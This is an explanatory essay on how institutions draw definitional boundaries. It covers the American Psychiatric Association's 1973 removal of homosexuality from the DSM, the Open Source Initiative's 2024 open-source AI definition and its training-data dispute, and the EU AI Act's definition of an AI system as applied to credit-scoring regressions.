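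The proposal reached the board of trustees on 15 December 1973, after an assembly of the local branches had approved it. Fifteen trustees heard three opponents, including the psychoanalysts Irving Bieber and Charles Socarides, and then voted 9 to 4 for the change, with 2 abstentions. One trustee suggested adding "necessarily", so that the text said homosexuality by itself did not necessarily constitute a disorder. The amended text passed 13 to 0, again with 2 abstentions. The association left the word out of the new entry when it reprinted the manual.

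Socarides and his allies collected more than 200 signatures and forced a referendum of the membership. The association announced the result on 8 April 1974. *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals* (Schmeck, 1974) reports 5,854 votes for the trustees' decision, 3,810 against and 367 abstentions. The trustees' decision was therefore supported by 58% of those who returned a ballot. About half of the roughly 20,000 members did not vote. Socarides later put the turnout at 25%, which does not fit these figures.

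### The category that stayed until 1987

The trustees replaced homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people attracted to their own sex who were disturbed by this attraction, were in conflict with it or wanted to change it. The new diagnosis followed from Spitzer's test, since these people were in distress, and it reassured psychiatrists who treated them. But the manual still described sexual deviations as including sexual interest in "objects other than people of the opposite sex", and a footnote acknowledged that this was inconsistent with the new entry.

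Gold had objected to the category before the vote. He pointed out that heterosexuals could also be in conflict over their orientation, and that many unhappy homosexuals were suffering from other people's bigotry. Spitzer's test did not distinguish distress that comes from within a person from distress with an outside cause.

In DSM-III (1980), the association replaced the category with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", meaning homosexuality that a person experiences as unwanted. Critics asked whether, by the same logic, people of colour who were unhappy about their race or short people who wished they were taller were mentally ill. The association had no good answer and dropped the diagnosis from the revised edition, DSM-III-R, in 1987.

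### A general definition

Spitzer had needed a general test for mental disorders to justify removing homosexuality from the manual, and the association soon wanted a formal definition. He and Jean Endicott published one in 1978 that made mental disorders a subset of medical disorders. Psychologists, who are not physicians, feared that this would give psychiatrists sole control of treatment. After the psychologists' professional body threatened to produce a rival manual, Spitzer's task force deleted the reference to medicine.

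DSM-III therefore contained the first official definition. It defined a mental disorder as a clinically significant behavioural or psychological pattern that occurs in an individual and typically comes with distress or disability. It also included an "inference" that the person has some behavioural, psychological or biological dysfunction, and that the problem does not lie only between the individual and society. *Definitions of "Mental Disorder" from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares this wording with the later editions. The parts of the definition have remained much the same, but their relative importance has changed.

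| Edition | Distress or disability | Dysfunction | Expectable responses to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-III (1980) | "Typically associated" with the disorder | Inferred | No clause |
| DSM-III-R (1987) and DSM-IV (1994) | Associated with it; a raised risk of death, pain, disability or loss of freedom also qualifies | Required | Excluded |
| DSM-5 (2013) | "Usually associated" with it | Required, and part of the opening sentence | Excluded |

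DSM-IV also required distress or impairment for many individual diagnoses, to avoid labelling mild problems as illness. When researchers applied that requirement to community surveys, the estimated share of adults with a mental disorder fell from 28% to 18%.

The current wording defines a mental disorder as a syndrome with a clinically significant disturbance in a person's thinking, emotional regulation or behaviour that reflects "a dysfunction in the psychological, biological, or developmental processes underlying mental functioning". Under this definition, disorders usually involve distress or disability, but a condition could in principle count as a disorder without either. The 2022 revision, DSM-5-TR, keeps this text.

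The change weakens the 1973 argument. Spitzer had removed homosexuality because it did not regularly cause distress or impairment, whereas Bieber and Socarides believed that it came from disordered development in childhood. Today they could restate that belief as a claim about a dysfunction in developmental processes. As a safeguard, the definition excludes sexual behaviour that society considers deviant unless it results from a dysfunction in the individual. But this safeguard depends on the meaning of "dysfunction", which the association does not define and which Bieber and Socarides would have disputed.

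The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes proposals for the manual's next edition that would make everyday functioning and quality of life part of a complete diagnosis. It also suggests changing "Statistical" in the manual's name to "Scientific".

### Grief after a death

A woman whose husband died three weeks ago may sleep badly, have no appetite, be unable to concentrate, feel exhausted and take no pleasure in anything. Under Spitzer's 1973 test, she would have a mental disorder, because grief regularly causes distress. Few people would call her mentally ill, so in 1987 the association added the clause on expectable responses, with the death of a loved one as its example.

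Clinicians diagnose from the criteria for each disorder and rarely consult the general definition, so the clause does not settle the matter. Major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms for two weeks, and this woman has five. DSM-III and its successors covered cases like hers with a "bereavement exclusion". Under the DSM-IV version, clinicians were not to diagnose depression in the first two months after a death unless the person had more serious signs, such as suicidal thoughts or a morbid conviction of worthlessness.

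The association removed the bereavement exclusion in DSM-5 in 2013. Supporters of removal argued that divorce or the loss of a job can produce the same symptoms, and that the manual made no exception for those. They also worried that doctors would overlook bereaved people who were dangerously depressed. Critics replied that doctors would now diagnose and medicate ordinary grief after two weeks. The association could also have resolved the inconsistency by extending the exclusion to other losses, as the social-work scholar Jerome Wakefield had proposed.

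DSM-5 replaced the two-month threshold with an open standard, in a note that clinicians should use their judgment, taking into account the person's history and how their culture expresses grief. In 2022 the association introduced a new threshold when it added prolonged grief disorder, a related diagnosis that an adult can receive only a year or more after the death.

### Harmful dysfunction

Wakefield had offered a general solution in two 1992 papers. He thought the DSM was right to require both harm and dysfunction, but that it could not separate disorders from other troubles without explaining what a dysfunction was. In his analysis, a condition is a disorder only if it harms the person and results from a dysfunction. Harm is a value judgment based on the standards of the person's culture. A dysfunction is the failure of some internal mechanism to do what natural selection designed it to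 do, which Wakefield regards as a matter of fact.

The widow's grief is harmful, but if humans evolved to grieve, nothing in her mind has malfunctioned. The analysis also excludes drapetomania, the "disease" a nineteenth-century doctor invented to explain why slaves ran away. Slaveholders thought running away was bad, but their disapproval did not make it a mental malfunction.

Someone might argue that sexual attraction evolved to produce children, and that exclusive homosexuality is therefore a dysfunction. Even if biologists proved this, Wakefield could deny that homosexuality is a disorder, because his definition also requires harm and homosexuality need not harm anyone. But many Americans in 1973 would have judged that it was harmful. Under his definition, a condition could therefore stop being a disorder because attitudes had changed, without any new discovery about the mind.

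The main objection is that the half that is supposed to be factual is hard to establish. Anatomists can work out what a heart is for, but nobody can observe what natural selection favoured in the minds of early humans, and it is easy to invent competing stories about sadness or sexual desire. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* takes a further objection from the philosopher Thomas Schramme, that a mechanism that suited an ancient environment may cause misery in a modern one. In that case the person may need treatment although nothing has malfunctioned.

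Wakefield has a partial answer, since people knew that eyes were for seeing long before anyone had heard of evolution. But he concedes, as Vacca and colleagues report, that analysing a concept rarely settles disputes about borderline cases, because most concepts are not precise enough. The association had wanted a definition largely for such cases.

### Whether a vote could settle it

Opponents of the 1973 decision have said ever since that science cannot be decided by a vote. Drescher points out that these opponents demanded the referendum, in which members voted on whether they favoured or opposed the trustees' decision. Bieber defended the referendum by arguing that the trustees had already put a scientific question to a vote, so the whole profession might as well take part. The opponents were somewhat inconsistent in demanding a vote, but that doesn't answer their objection to deciding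 science by one.

The referendum was a poor measure of scientific opinion. Before it, members received a letter from the association's leading figures. In it they avoided the subject of homosexuality and warned that overturning the decision would embarrass the profession. Spitzer and Gold had drafted the letter, and the National Gay Task Force had paid for the mailing, which the letter did not disclose. An investigating committee under Fritz Redlich called this unwise but not unethical. It rejected Socarides's claim that disclosure would have changed the result, which would have required more than 1,000 voters to switch sides. The committee still objected to the whole procedure, writing that "Referenda on facts of science makes no sense", and also criticized the trustees for voting on scientific questions.

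Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, defend voting in some circumstances. Scientists use a similar process to review grant applications and manuscripts, and a profession sometimes has to decide before the evidence settles the question. Psychiatrists had patients to treat and insurers asking for diagnostic codes, so they could not wait indefinitely. In their view, the losing side mainly resented that what they considered the wrong group had authority, because psychoanalysts had lost out to younger researchers who trusted surveys and experiments over clinical experience.

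A stronger reply is that the vote did not have to settle a fact. The claim that homosexual men are always disturbed in other ways is empirical, and Hooker's evidence counted against it. The belief of some psychoanalysts that hostile fathers or overprotective mothers cause homosexuality is also empirical, and a vote could not make it true or false. But psychiatrists could have agreed about both claims and still disagreed about whether a contented, capable person has a disorder because his desires differ from most people's. That depends on which differences are bad for someone and on what a list of disorders is for, and more data about the person would not settle either question.

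This reply is awkward for the association because psychiatrists know more than other people about the facts of mental illness but have no special authority over what makes a life go badly. If the question was partly one of values, the people with the most at stake had a claim to be heard, but they had no vote and had to break into the meetings to get a hearing. In December 1974 the trustees accepted Redlich's findings on the letter but avoided deciding which questions members should be allowed to vote on.

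## The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, 2024

"Open source" has had a fairly settled meaning in software since 1998, when Bruce Perens and others founded the Open Source Initiative. The non-profit maintains the Open Source Definition, which Perens wrote, and approves the licences that meet it. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) lists the definition's main criteria: anyone may redistribute the program, the source code is available, people may make modified versions, and the licence does not discriminate. A program either meets the definition or does not. The initiative has no trademark on the phrase, so it can do little more than criticize a company that misuses it. But most programmers accept its definition, and Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* argues that this history gives the initiative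 a special position in defining the term for AI.

The software definition requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine. Someone who has only those instructions can run the program but can hardly change it.

A language model has no single equivalent of source code. Its developer writes one program to train it and another to run it, but its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the parameters that the training program sets by processing data. People don't write the weights and can't read them as they would a program. They usually change a model by training the finished weights a little further on new examples, which doesn't require the original data, but they may well need that data to find out why the model repeats a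 certain falsehood. As *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out, a developer can publish or withhold each of these parts separately, and experts disagree about which ones the "open source" label requires.

### From the first workshops to version 1.0

The Open Source Initiative began work on the definition with podcasts and panel discussions in 2022. It planned to draft the text during 2024 and finish in 2025, but its partners thought this was too slow because companies were already using the label loosely and European regulators might write their own definition first. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. According to the initiative, the board also wanted support from developers, users and people affected by AI decisions. It wanted examples of existing systems that met the definition, which ruled out any text so strict that no existing system met it.

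Unlike the psychiatrists, the initiative sought outsiders, hiring a consultancy to recruit volunteers, especially from Africa and other regions that such discussions often leave out. In late 2023, participants at workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa adapted four freedoms from the free-software movement: to use, study, modify and share a system.

In early 2024, four working groups with 32 members in all considered which parts of an AI system people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. Each group studied one example: Meta's Llama 2, the research models BLOOM and Pythia, and OpenCV, an image-processing software library. Two of the eight people in the Llama group worked for Meta. Members voted on whether people needed each component, such as the weights or the training data, for those purposes.

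The organizers compared each component's total votes with the average. Components with more than twice the average were "required", and those with 1.5 to 2 times the average were "likely required". Training data fell into the next class, "maybe required", according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report on working group recommendations*. The organizers drew the line just above that class, so the next draft did not require the data. They pointed to a large drop in votes there, although the initiative later called the line arbitrary and described it as a hypothesis to test.

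In September 2024 a developer posting as samj on the Open Source Initiative's forum recounted the votes. Of the four groups, only the Llama group had been able to cast negative votes. According to the figures in the initiative's *We heard you*, the official total for training data was 20, but it was 28 without the negative votes. Staff conceded that samj was right and apologized. The initiative later maintained that the correction did not change the outcome, which seems true under its own rule. The totals that samj posted average about 19.6 votes per component, so "likely required" would have begun at about 29.4, and training data fell two votes short. Samj preferred to sort the components into two clusters, which put training data among the required ones.

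Adding the votes for the four freedoms together was a bigger flaw than the miscount, because it gave a low score to any component that mattered mainly for one freedom. The definition promises all four, so a component that is essential for studying a system is essential even if the other three freedoms don't depend on it. Of the 28 votes, 15 were for needing the data to study a system, and only six for needing it to modify one. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in the Llama group who had voted to require the data, thought the members had split about evenly. But he considered the arithmetic irrelevant, because he saw leaving the data out as a political decision that the initiative was entitled to make.

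Volunteers then tested the draft on 13 systems. The organizers wanted to know whether a definition that did not require the training data would include Pythia but exclude Llama, Grok and Phi. As Spitzer had done with the diagnosis of homosexuality, they checked the wording against cases they already felt sure about. On 10 and 11 October, 18 experts met in Paris to discuss training data, by then the most disputed subject. The initiative released version 1.0 on 28 October, before the white paper from that meeting was finished.

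### What a developer must publish

Under the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition, an AI system is open source if its terms let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. The developer must also supply code, parameters and "data information".

Developers must release the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under a licence the initiative has approved. The software definition never required developers to publish their compilers. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the initiative explains that compilers are standardized and training code is not. Developers must also make the parameters available under approved "terms". The definition uses that word instead of "licence" because courts have not settled whether parameters can be copyrighted.

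Data information means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all of it, including where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list the data that is publicly available or for sale and say where to get it.

Under the definition, developers may withhold the training data. For example, a hospital that trains a model on its patients' scans could publish the code, the weights and a detailed description of the scans but keep the scans private, and the model would still be open source. Another hospital could use the description to assemble a similar collection from its own patients.

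The wording leaves some room for evasion. It does not define "unshareable" data, and it does not clearly require developers to publish data they could lawfully share. The initiative adds that requirement only in its answers to questions. "Substantially equivalent" is also open to interpretation and hard to apply, since the initiative acknowledges that even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably.

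### Which models pass

In the volunteers' review, Pythia, OLMo, T5, Amber and CrystalCoder passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The initiative gave only general reasons, namely missing components or unsuitable legal terms, but the clause that decides the best-known cases is fairly easy to identify.

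| Model | Developer | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | Passes | Code, weights and training data are all available |
| OLMo | Ai2 | Passes | Code, weights and training data are all available |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Nearly passes | The licence forbids some uses, so people cannot use the model for any purpose |
| Mixtral | Mistral | Fails | The licence is free, but the training code and data information are missing |
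| Llama 2 | Meta | Fails | The licence restricts use, and the training code and data information are missing |

Meta's licence for Llama 2 required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the model's release to ask for separate permission. This clause would fail both the 2024 definition and the initiative's 1998 definition of open-source software. The initiative had objected to Meta's use of "open source" in 2023, before it had a definition for AI. Without the clause, Llama 2 would still fail the 2024 definition because Meta did not release the required code and data information.

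Most volunteers could not finish the review because they could not find the necessary documents. The initiative describes the results as a learning exercise, not as certification. In future it will assess only legal terms, as it does for software, so no official body decides whether a developer has described its data in enough detail.

### The argument over training data

Many free-software advocates think the definition gives up the most important requirement. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, argues that a similar dataset is not the original, so outsiders cannot reproduce how the developer built the system. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarizes this objection. A contributor to Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, warned on its mailing list (2024) that the rule lets developers of "open source" AI hide their original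 datasets. Perens called the result "less than Open Source" in an online post quoted in The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024). He would have applied the old definition to both the software and the training data.

The initiative's first answer is that practitioners do not work with training data when they modify a model. That is often true, but it is a much weaker answer for people who want to study a model. A researcher who suspects that a model has memorized part of its training text needs that text for comparison. The initiative's own *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) contains a good counterexample. It praises a study in which researchers inserted new information into OLMo's training data and watched the model memorize and forget it, and it attributes this to OLMo being open source. But the researchers used the full dataset, which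 a developer can withhold and still meet the definition.

The second answer, that the law can prevent developers from publishing training data, is harder to dismiss. Patients may agree to the use of their records for training but not to publication. European copyright law lets developers mine some protected works for training without letting them redistribute copies. The rules also differ between countries. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) mentions Italy's state copyright on images of Michelangelo's *David*. If developers had to publish all their training data, open-source AI would be limited to data that anyone can share anywhere, while closed competitors could train on much more.

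One participant on the forum noted that such a rule might exclude even Pythia. EleutherAI had shared the model's dataset, but some of the works in it were not openly licensed. A strict definition might have had almost no examples in 2024, which would have broken the board's condition. This has since become less of a problem. By September 2025, EleutherAI had released Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, and the initiative reported that Ai2 was developing models entirely on open datasets. Medical models remain difficult because more openly licensed text doesn't resolve concerns about patients' privacy.

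A developer may be legally unable to publish its training data, but that doesn't explain why the resulting model should have the same name as one that anyone can rebuild. Critics don't want to ban models whose data can't be published. Zacchiroli thought the draft could be a good definition of something, but that the broad name "open source AI" should require the data. He hoped for a definition with more than one level. The Open Source Initiative prefers a single boundary because it thinks companies could more easily abuse a label with levels.

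There is also a practical argument that the data matters less than either side supposes. Heise online's *AI definition* reports that, according to some people, small developers could not afford to retrain a large model even if they had all its components. That is a fair point about retraining, but a researcher can search a dataset for errors or private information for much less money.

### The companies' objection

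Meta rejected the definition on the day of its release. A spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2024), "There is no single open source AI definition", and said that earlier definitions did not fit the complexity of fast-changing AI models. Companies have particular reason to resist the data rule, because a developer that lists its sources shows competitors how it built the model and shows copyright owners which of their works it used.

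The complexity of AI explains why the old definition needed interpreting, but a limit on the number of users is an ordinary commercial restriction that has little to do with that complexity. Meta has a better case on data, where the definition adds a new requirement that even its supporters admit is demanding. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, defended the rule in The Decoder by noting that it requires far more transparency than most AI companies offer. Other companies complained about the process because, although they had employees among the volunteers, the drafting moved too fast for them to agree on an official position.

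### Why the label has legal value in Europe

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Those outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. The Act never defines "open source", as the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes, so the Commission had to interpret the term.

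In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) set a test based on the licence, what the developer publishes and how the developer earns money. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it bans commercial use or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

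The developer also must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The Commission treats a developer as charging if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there, or if it collects users' personal data for anything except security. Paid services are acceptable if they are purely optional, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

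| | Open Source Initiative | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on use | None | Proportionate safety restrictions allowed |
| Weights | Required | Required |
| Training code | Required in full | Not required |
| Training data | Enough detail to build an equivalent system | Not part of the test, but the provider still owes a public summary |
| Earning money from the model | No separate rule | Can end the exemption |
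| Models with systemic risk | Same rule as for others | No exemption |

A model released the way Mistral released Mixtral fails the initiative's test but could pass the Commission's. BLOOM might also pass the Commission's test, if the Commission considered its restrictions a proportionate response to serious risks. Llama 2 fails both, because the guidelines rule out limits on users like the one it imposes. Meta could not get the exemption for Llama 3.1 405B even by publishing everything about it, because the model is above the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk.

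Lawmakers justified the exemption partly on the ground that open models are already transparent. The Commission's test doesn't fit that reason very well, because the documents exempt developers can skip would describe how they trained and tested the model, and published weights reveal little about either. If transparency is the purpose, the exemption covers too many models, and the initiative's requirement for training code would fix much of the problem. But the Act is also meant to encourage research and business, and free weights may be enough for that. The Commission also recognized that an open licence may reveal little about the data, which is why these developers must still publish the summary and follow copyright law.

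### Adoption and dispute since 2024

The organizations that endorsed version 1.0 at its release included the Mozilla Foundation, Bloomberg, the software company SUSE and the French government's digital directorate. EleutherAI and LLM360, which develop models that met the definition, also endorsed it, but none of the largest commercial AI developers did.

Bradley Kuhn and Luke Faraone ran for the initiative's board in early 2025 on similar platforms opposing the definition. The founder of a group with a competing "Open Weight Definition" accused the initiative of trying to silence its critics, according to FOSS Force. Perens and Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, had not changed their minds about the definition a year after its release.

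Some developers moved closer to the definition without meeting it. In January 2025, slides for the OSPO Alliance (2025) listed IBM's Granite, Llama and Mixtral among the systems that did not comply. By September the initiative was praising the gradual release of more training code and infrastructure for Granite and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It still complained that many people said "open source AI" when they meant only that the weights were available. In the public debate of 2026, companies have increasingly used the term "open weights" when arguing for that kind of release, which at least distinguishes it from open source.

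The Mozilla Foundation had endorsed the initiative's yes-or-no definition, but Mozilla has meanwhile put its effort into a different approach. In August 2026 its president, Mark Surman, promoted a framework he had written with researchers and others, which describes how open each part of a system is. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* presents openness as a gradient. Researchers can learn more about a model from the framework than from a label, but a regulator deciding whether a developer owes documentation still needs to draw a line somewhere on the gradient, and the framework omits one by design.

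*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls the initiative's definition an influential reference point but finds no single agreed meaning of "open-source AI". In October 2025, speakers at the All Things Open session *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) were due to discuss recommendations to the board for an updated version. A year later, the initiative held the first of several meetings on the definition's future (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026). The initiative's website still listed version 1.0 when it published *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December.

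## The definition of an AI system in the OECD and the European Union

Most of the EU's AI Act applies to "AI systems", though it has separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers took their definition of "AI system", with small changes, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD wrote the first version in 2019 for a set of non-binding principles, but the Act uses the definition to determine whether a company has legal duties.

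OECD countries revised the text in November 2023, while the EU was finishing its negotiations. They wanted it to cover generative AI, and the OECD also hoped to align its wording with policy work in the EU and Japan.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As in 2023 |
| What the system does | Makes its outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As in 2023 |
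| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Adds "content" | As in 2023 |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | As in 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems differ in their "levels of autonomy" | As in 2019 |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Systems also differ in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

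The OECD dropped "human-defined" because developers do not write down all of a modern system's objectives. ChatGPT, for example, acquired some of its objectives by imitating human text and others from people's ratings of its answers. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers programs that produce text, images or video. It replaced "real" with "physical" because contrasting "real" with "virtual" implied that virtual environments were not real.

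The OECD reworded its sentence on autonomy because it worried that readers would take "varying levels" to mean that a single system's autonomy goes up and down. The new wording describes how AI systems differ from one another. In both OECD versions, the sentence follows the main definition and does not exclude any system. The EU kept the older phrase but put it inside the main definition, where it became a condition that every AI system has to meet.

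### The list of techniques in the 2021 draft

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, instead had an annex listing the methods that counted as AI, including machine learning, general statistical procedures and optimisation methods. As Poretschkin recounts in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), critics mainly objected that the list would cover a lot of conventional software. Some legal scholars also feared that it would miss techniques nobody had invented yet, and doubted that the EU could update it fast enough.

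In a 2022 compromise draft, the Council, which represents the member states, deleted the annex and instead described the techniques in two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. The Council gave logistic regression, an old and simple statistical method, as an example of machine learning. The final Act has neither the annex nor that example.

The list's one real advantage was that a company could look up its method to see whether the definition covered it. Without the list, companies and regulators have to argue about what "infers" means.

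### Elements that exclude very little

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) appeared four days later, and the European Commission formally adopted them that July with the passages on excluded systems unchanged. The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment.

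In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada examines how much each element of the definition excludes. All software is machine-based, and the Commission extends the term to biological systems that can compute. Objectives may be explicit or implicit. The list of outputs begins with "such as", so other outputs also count, and outputs only need to be capable of influencing something. A spell checker that follows fixed rules and a program that calculates income tax both meet all four criteria.

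Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning in use, so the same input may later produce a different output. Because the Act uses the word "may", adaptiveness is optional, and a model that its developer froze before release can still be an AI system.

An AI system must have some autonomy, but only a little. A recital sets the requirement at "some degree of independence" from human involvement, and the European Commission accepts a program that waits for someone to type in the data, as long as nobody controls the output by hand or specifies it exactly. Poretschkin points out that autonomy could mean automation, which ordinary software also has, or it could mean that the output does not follow from rules people wrote, which is almost the same thing as inference. On either reading, autonomy adds little to the definition, though a system's level of autonomy affects how much human oversight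 its provider has to plan for.

### What it means to infer

The definition therefore relies on inference to separate AI from other software. For the OECD, a system infers when it uses a model to compute an output from an input. An image-recognition program does this when it runs a photograph's pixels through a neural network and returns the label "cat". This meaning of inference describes a system in use, and it would fit many programs that hardly anyone calls AI.

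Recital 12 of the Act gives "infer" a second meaning, the ability to derive models or algorithms from data. The European Commission emphasises this meaning and reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to how developers build a system. A spam filter qualifies if its developers used a training program to derive the filter's model from e-mails that people had labelled as spam or not spam. A filter that follows a programmer's rule to block every message containing the word "lottery" does not qualify, because the recital excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

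But the recital also includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which do not learn from data. The Commission's example is early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which combined facts and rules supplied by doctors to reach a conclusion about a patient. People wrote every rule, so these systems must qualify as AI because they chain rules together to reach conclusions nobody wrote down. A long enough tax program does something similar, and neither the Act nor the guidelines specifies how much chaining is enough.

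### The four kinds of excluded system

The European Commission describes four kinds of software that may fall outside the definition.

Basic data processing is the easiest case. A database that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month and a dashboard that charts sales by region both follow explicit instructions. Neither involves learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage.

Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good solution when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote. The Commission excludes the program because it doesn't learn from data, but that reason would also exclude the medical expert system. Looking ahead through chess moves is also a search method, and elsewhere the guidelines include "search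 and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI.

The exclusion for mathematical optimisation covers some systems that use machine learning. For example, weather forecasters can train a model to approximate how clouds form and use its estimates to make an established physical simulation run faster. The Commission excludes such systems because the learned part speeds up a known calculation without changing how the system makes decisions. It adds that long-established use of a system may indicate that it does only basic data processing.

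Simple prediction systems include those that forecast tomorrow's temperature as last week's average or estimate a customer's wait from the mean of past waiting times. The Commission concedes that such systems may technically count as machine learning, but it excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". It doesn't say which rules are basic. Read literally, the test would also exclude a large neural network from the Act if it forecast no better than an average.

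The Irish Council for Civil Liberties attacked this reasoning as soon as the guidelines came out. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls the age of a method irrelevant and says the guidelines contradict recital 12. Under the recital, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing". The Commission writes that some optimisation models have the capacity to infer but do not transcend basic data processing, which is consistent with the recital only if "infer" has two meanings.

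### Logistic regression and credit scores

The dispute matters most for credit scoring. Under the Act, a system intended to assess people's creditworthiness is "high-risk", and from 2 December 2027 its provider will have duties on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. But only an AI system can be high-risk, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm. In the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), financial firms stressed that most credit scores come from traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees.

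A logistic regression estimates the probability that a borrower will default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are facts about the borrower, such as income or the number of late payments. The w's are weights, and b is a constant. An analyst decides which facts to include, and a computer then finds the weights that minimize a measure of error on the records of past borrowers. Developers train neural networks on the same principle. A neural network with a single unit and this output formula is a logistic regression.

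The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Financial firms take this to mean that regression is outside the Act. The ICCL thinks the Commission excluded only tools that make such calculations faster, and that the Act still covers a regression that helps make decisions about people. Villalobos-Quesada also thinks this meaning is more likely. Poretschkin finds the sentence confusing on any reading, because developing a regression model doesn't normally involve speeding up or approximating an optimisation method.

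The wording may be unclear because the Commission was divided. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says it and other financial groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower interpretation.

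Leaseurope argues that these models are deterministic, easy to interpret and fixed once in use. This may be true, but the definition doesn't depend on whether a system is deterministic or interpretable, and it makes adaptiveness optional. The association also calls logistic regression "rule-based", although the weights come from data. The industry's better argument is that the recital was meant to exclude "simpler traditional software", and anyone can read a scorecard line by line. But lawmakers named credit scoring as a high-risk use, and they would probably have said so if they had meant to leave out the most common way of doing it.

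### Two scorecards

Poretschkin and his co-author Tabea Naeven built two scorecards to see what setting the boundary of the definition at logistic regression would mean in practice. They used a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, some of whom had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment. They removed age and number of dependents for ethical reasons, trained both scorecards on 70% of the records and tested them on the rest.

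Lenders usually sort each fact about a borrower into bands before they run the regression. For the first card, an algorithm searched for the cut-off points that best separated borrowers who defaulted from those who didn't, and another automated procedure then chose which facts to use. For the second card, the researchers set the bands by hand after studying tables of default rates, and chose the facts themselves. Both cards then used logistic regression to find the weights.

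| | Automated card | Hand-made card |
|---|---|---|
| Bands for monthly income | 8 | 5 |
| Points for no recent payment 30–59 days late | 8 | 8 |
| Points for one such payment | −13 | −14 |
| Chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter | 85.2% | 85.0% |

On both cards, a 20-point change in score halves or doubles the odds that a person will repay. One late payment lowers the score by 21 points on the first card and 22 on the second, so it slightly more than halves the odds on both.

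Poretschkin and Naeven grade systems by how much the data determine. At level 0, people specify everything. At level 1, the data only set the numbers in a fixed formula, and at level 2 they also select from options listed by people. At level 3, the data determine the structure, as when an algorithm builds its own bands. At level 4, which includes large language models, the data determine even the features the system uses. The automated card is at level 3 and the hand-made card is at level 1. Level 3 is AI under the Act and level 0 is not, but Poretschkin and Naeven consider levels 1 and 2 unclear. If regression alone is not enough, only the automated card is an AI system.

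A borrower refused by a scorecard would have little reason to care how it was built. The distinction would also give lenders a reason to have staff redraw the bands and pick the variables by hand, which could take a scorecard out of the Act without making it any fairer. How a developer built the model is a poor proxy for the risk that a person is wrongly refused a loan.

Villalobos-Quesada also could not firmly determine whether the definition covers SPIDeRR, a logistic regression that estimates from an online questionnaire whether someone has a rheumatic disease. It derived its weights from data during development, which looks like inference, but in use it applies a fixed formula that a person could work out on paper. She warns that such uncertainty may encourage overly cautious readings of the definition, which her research group has already observed in practice.

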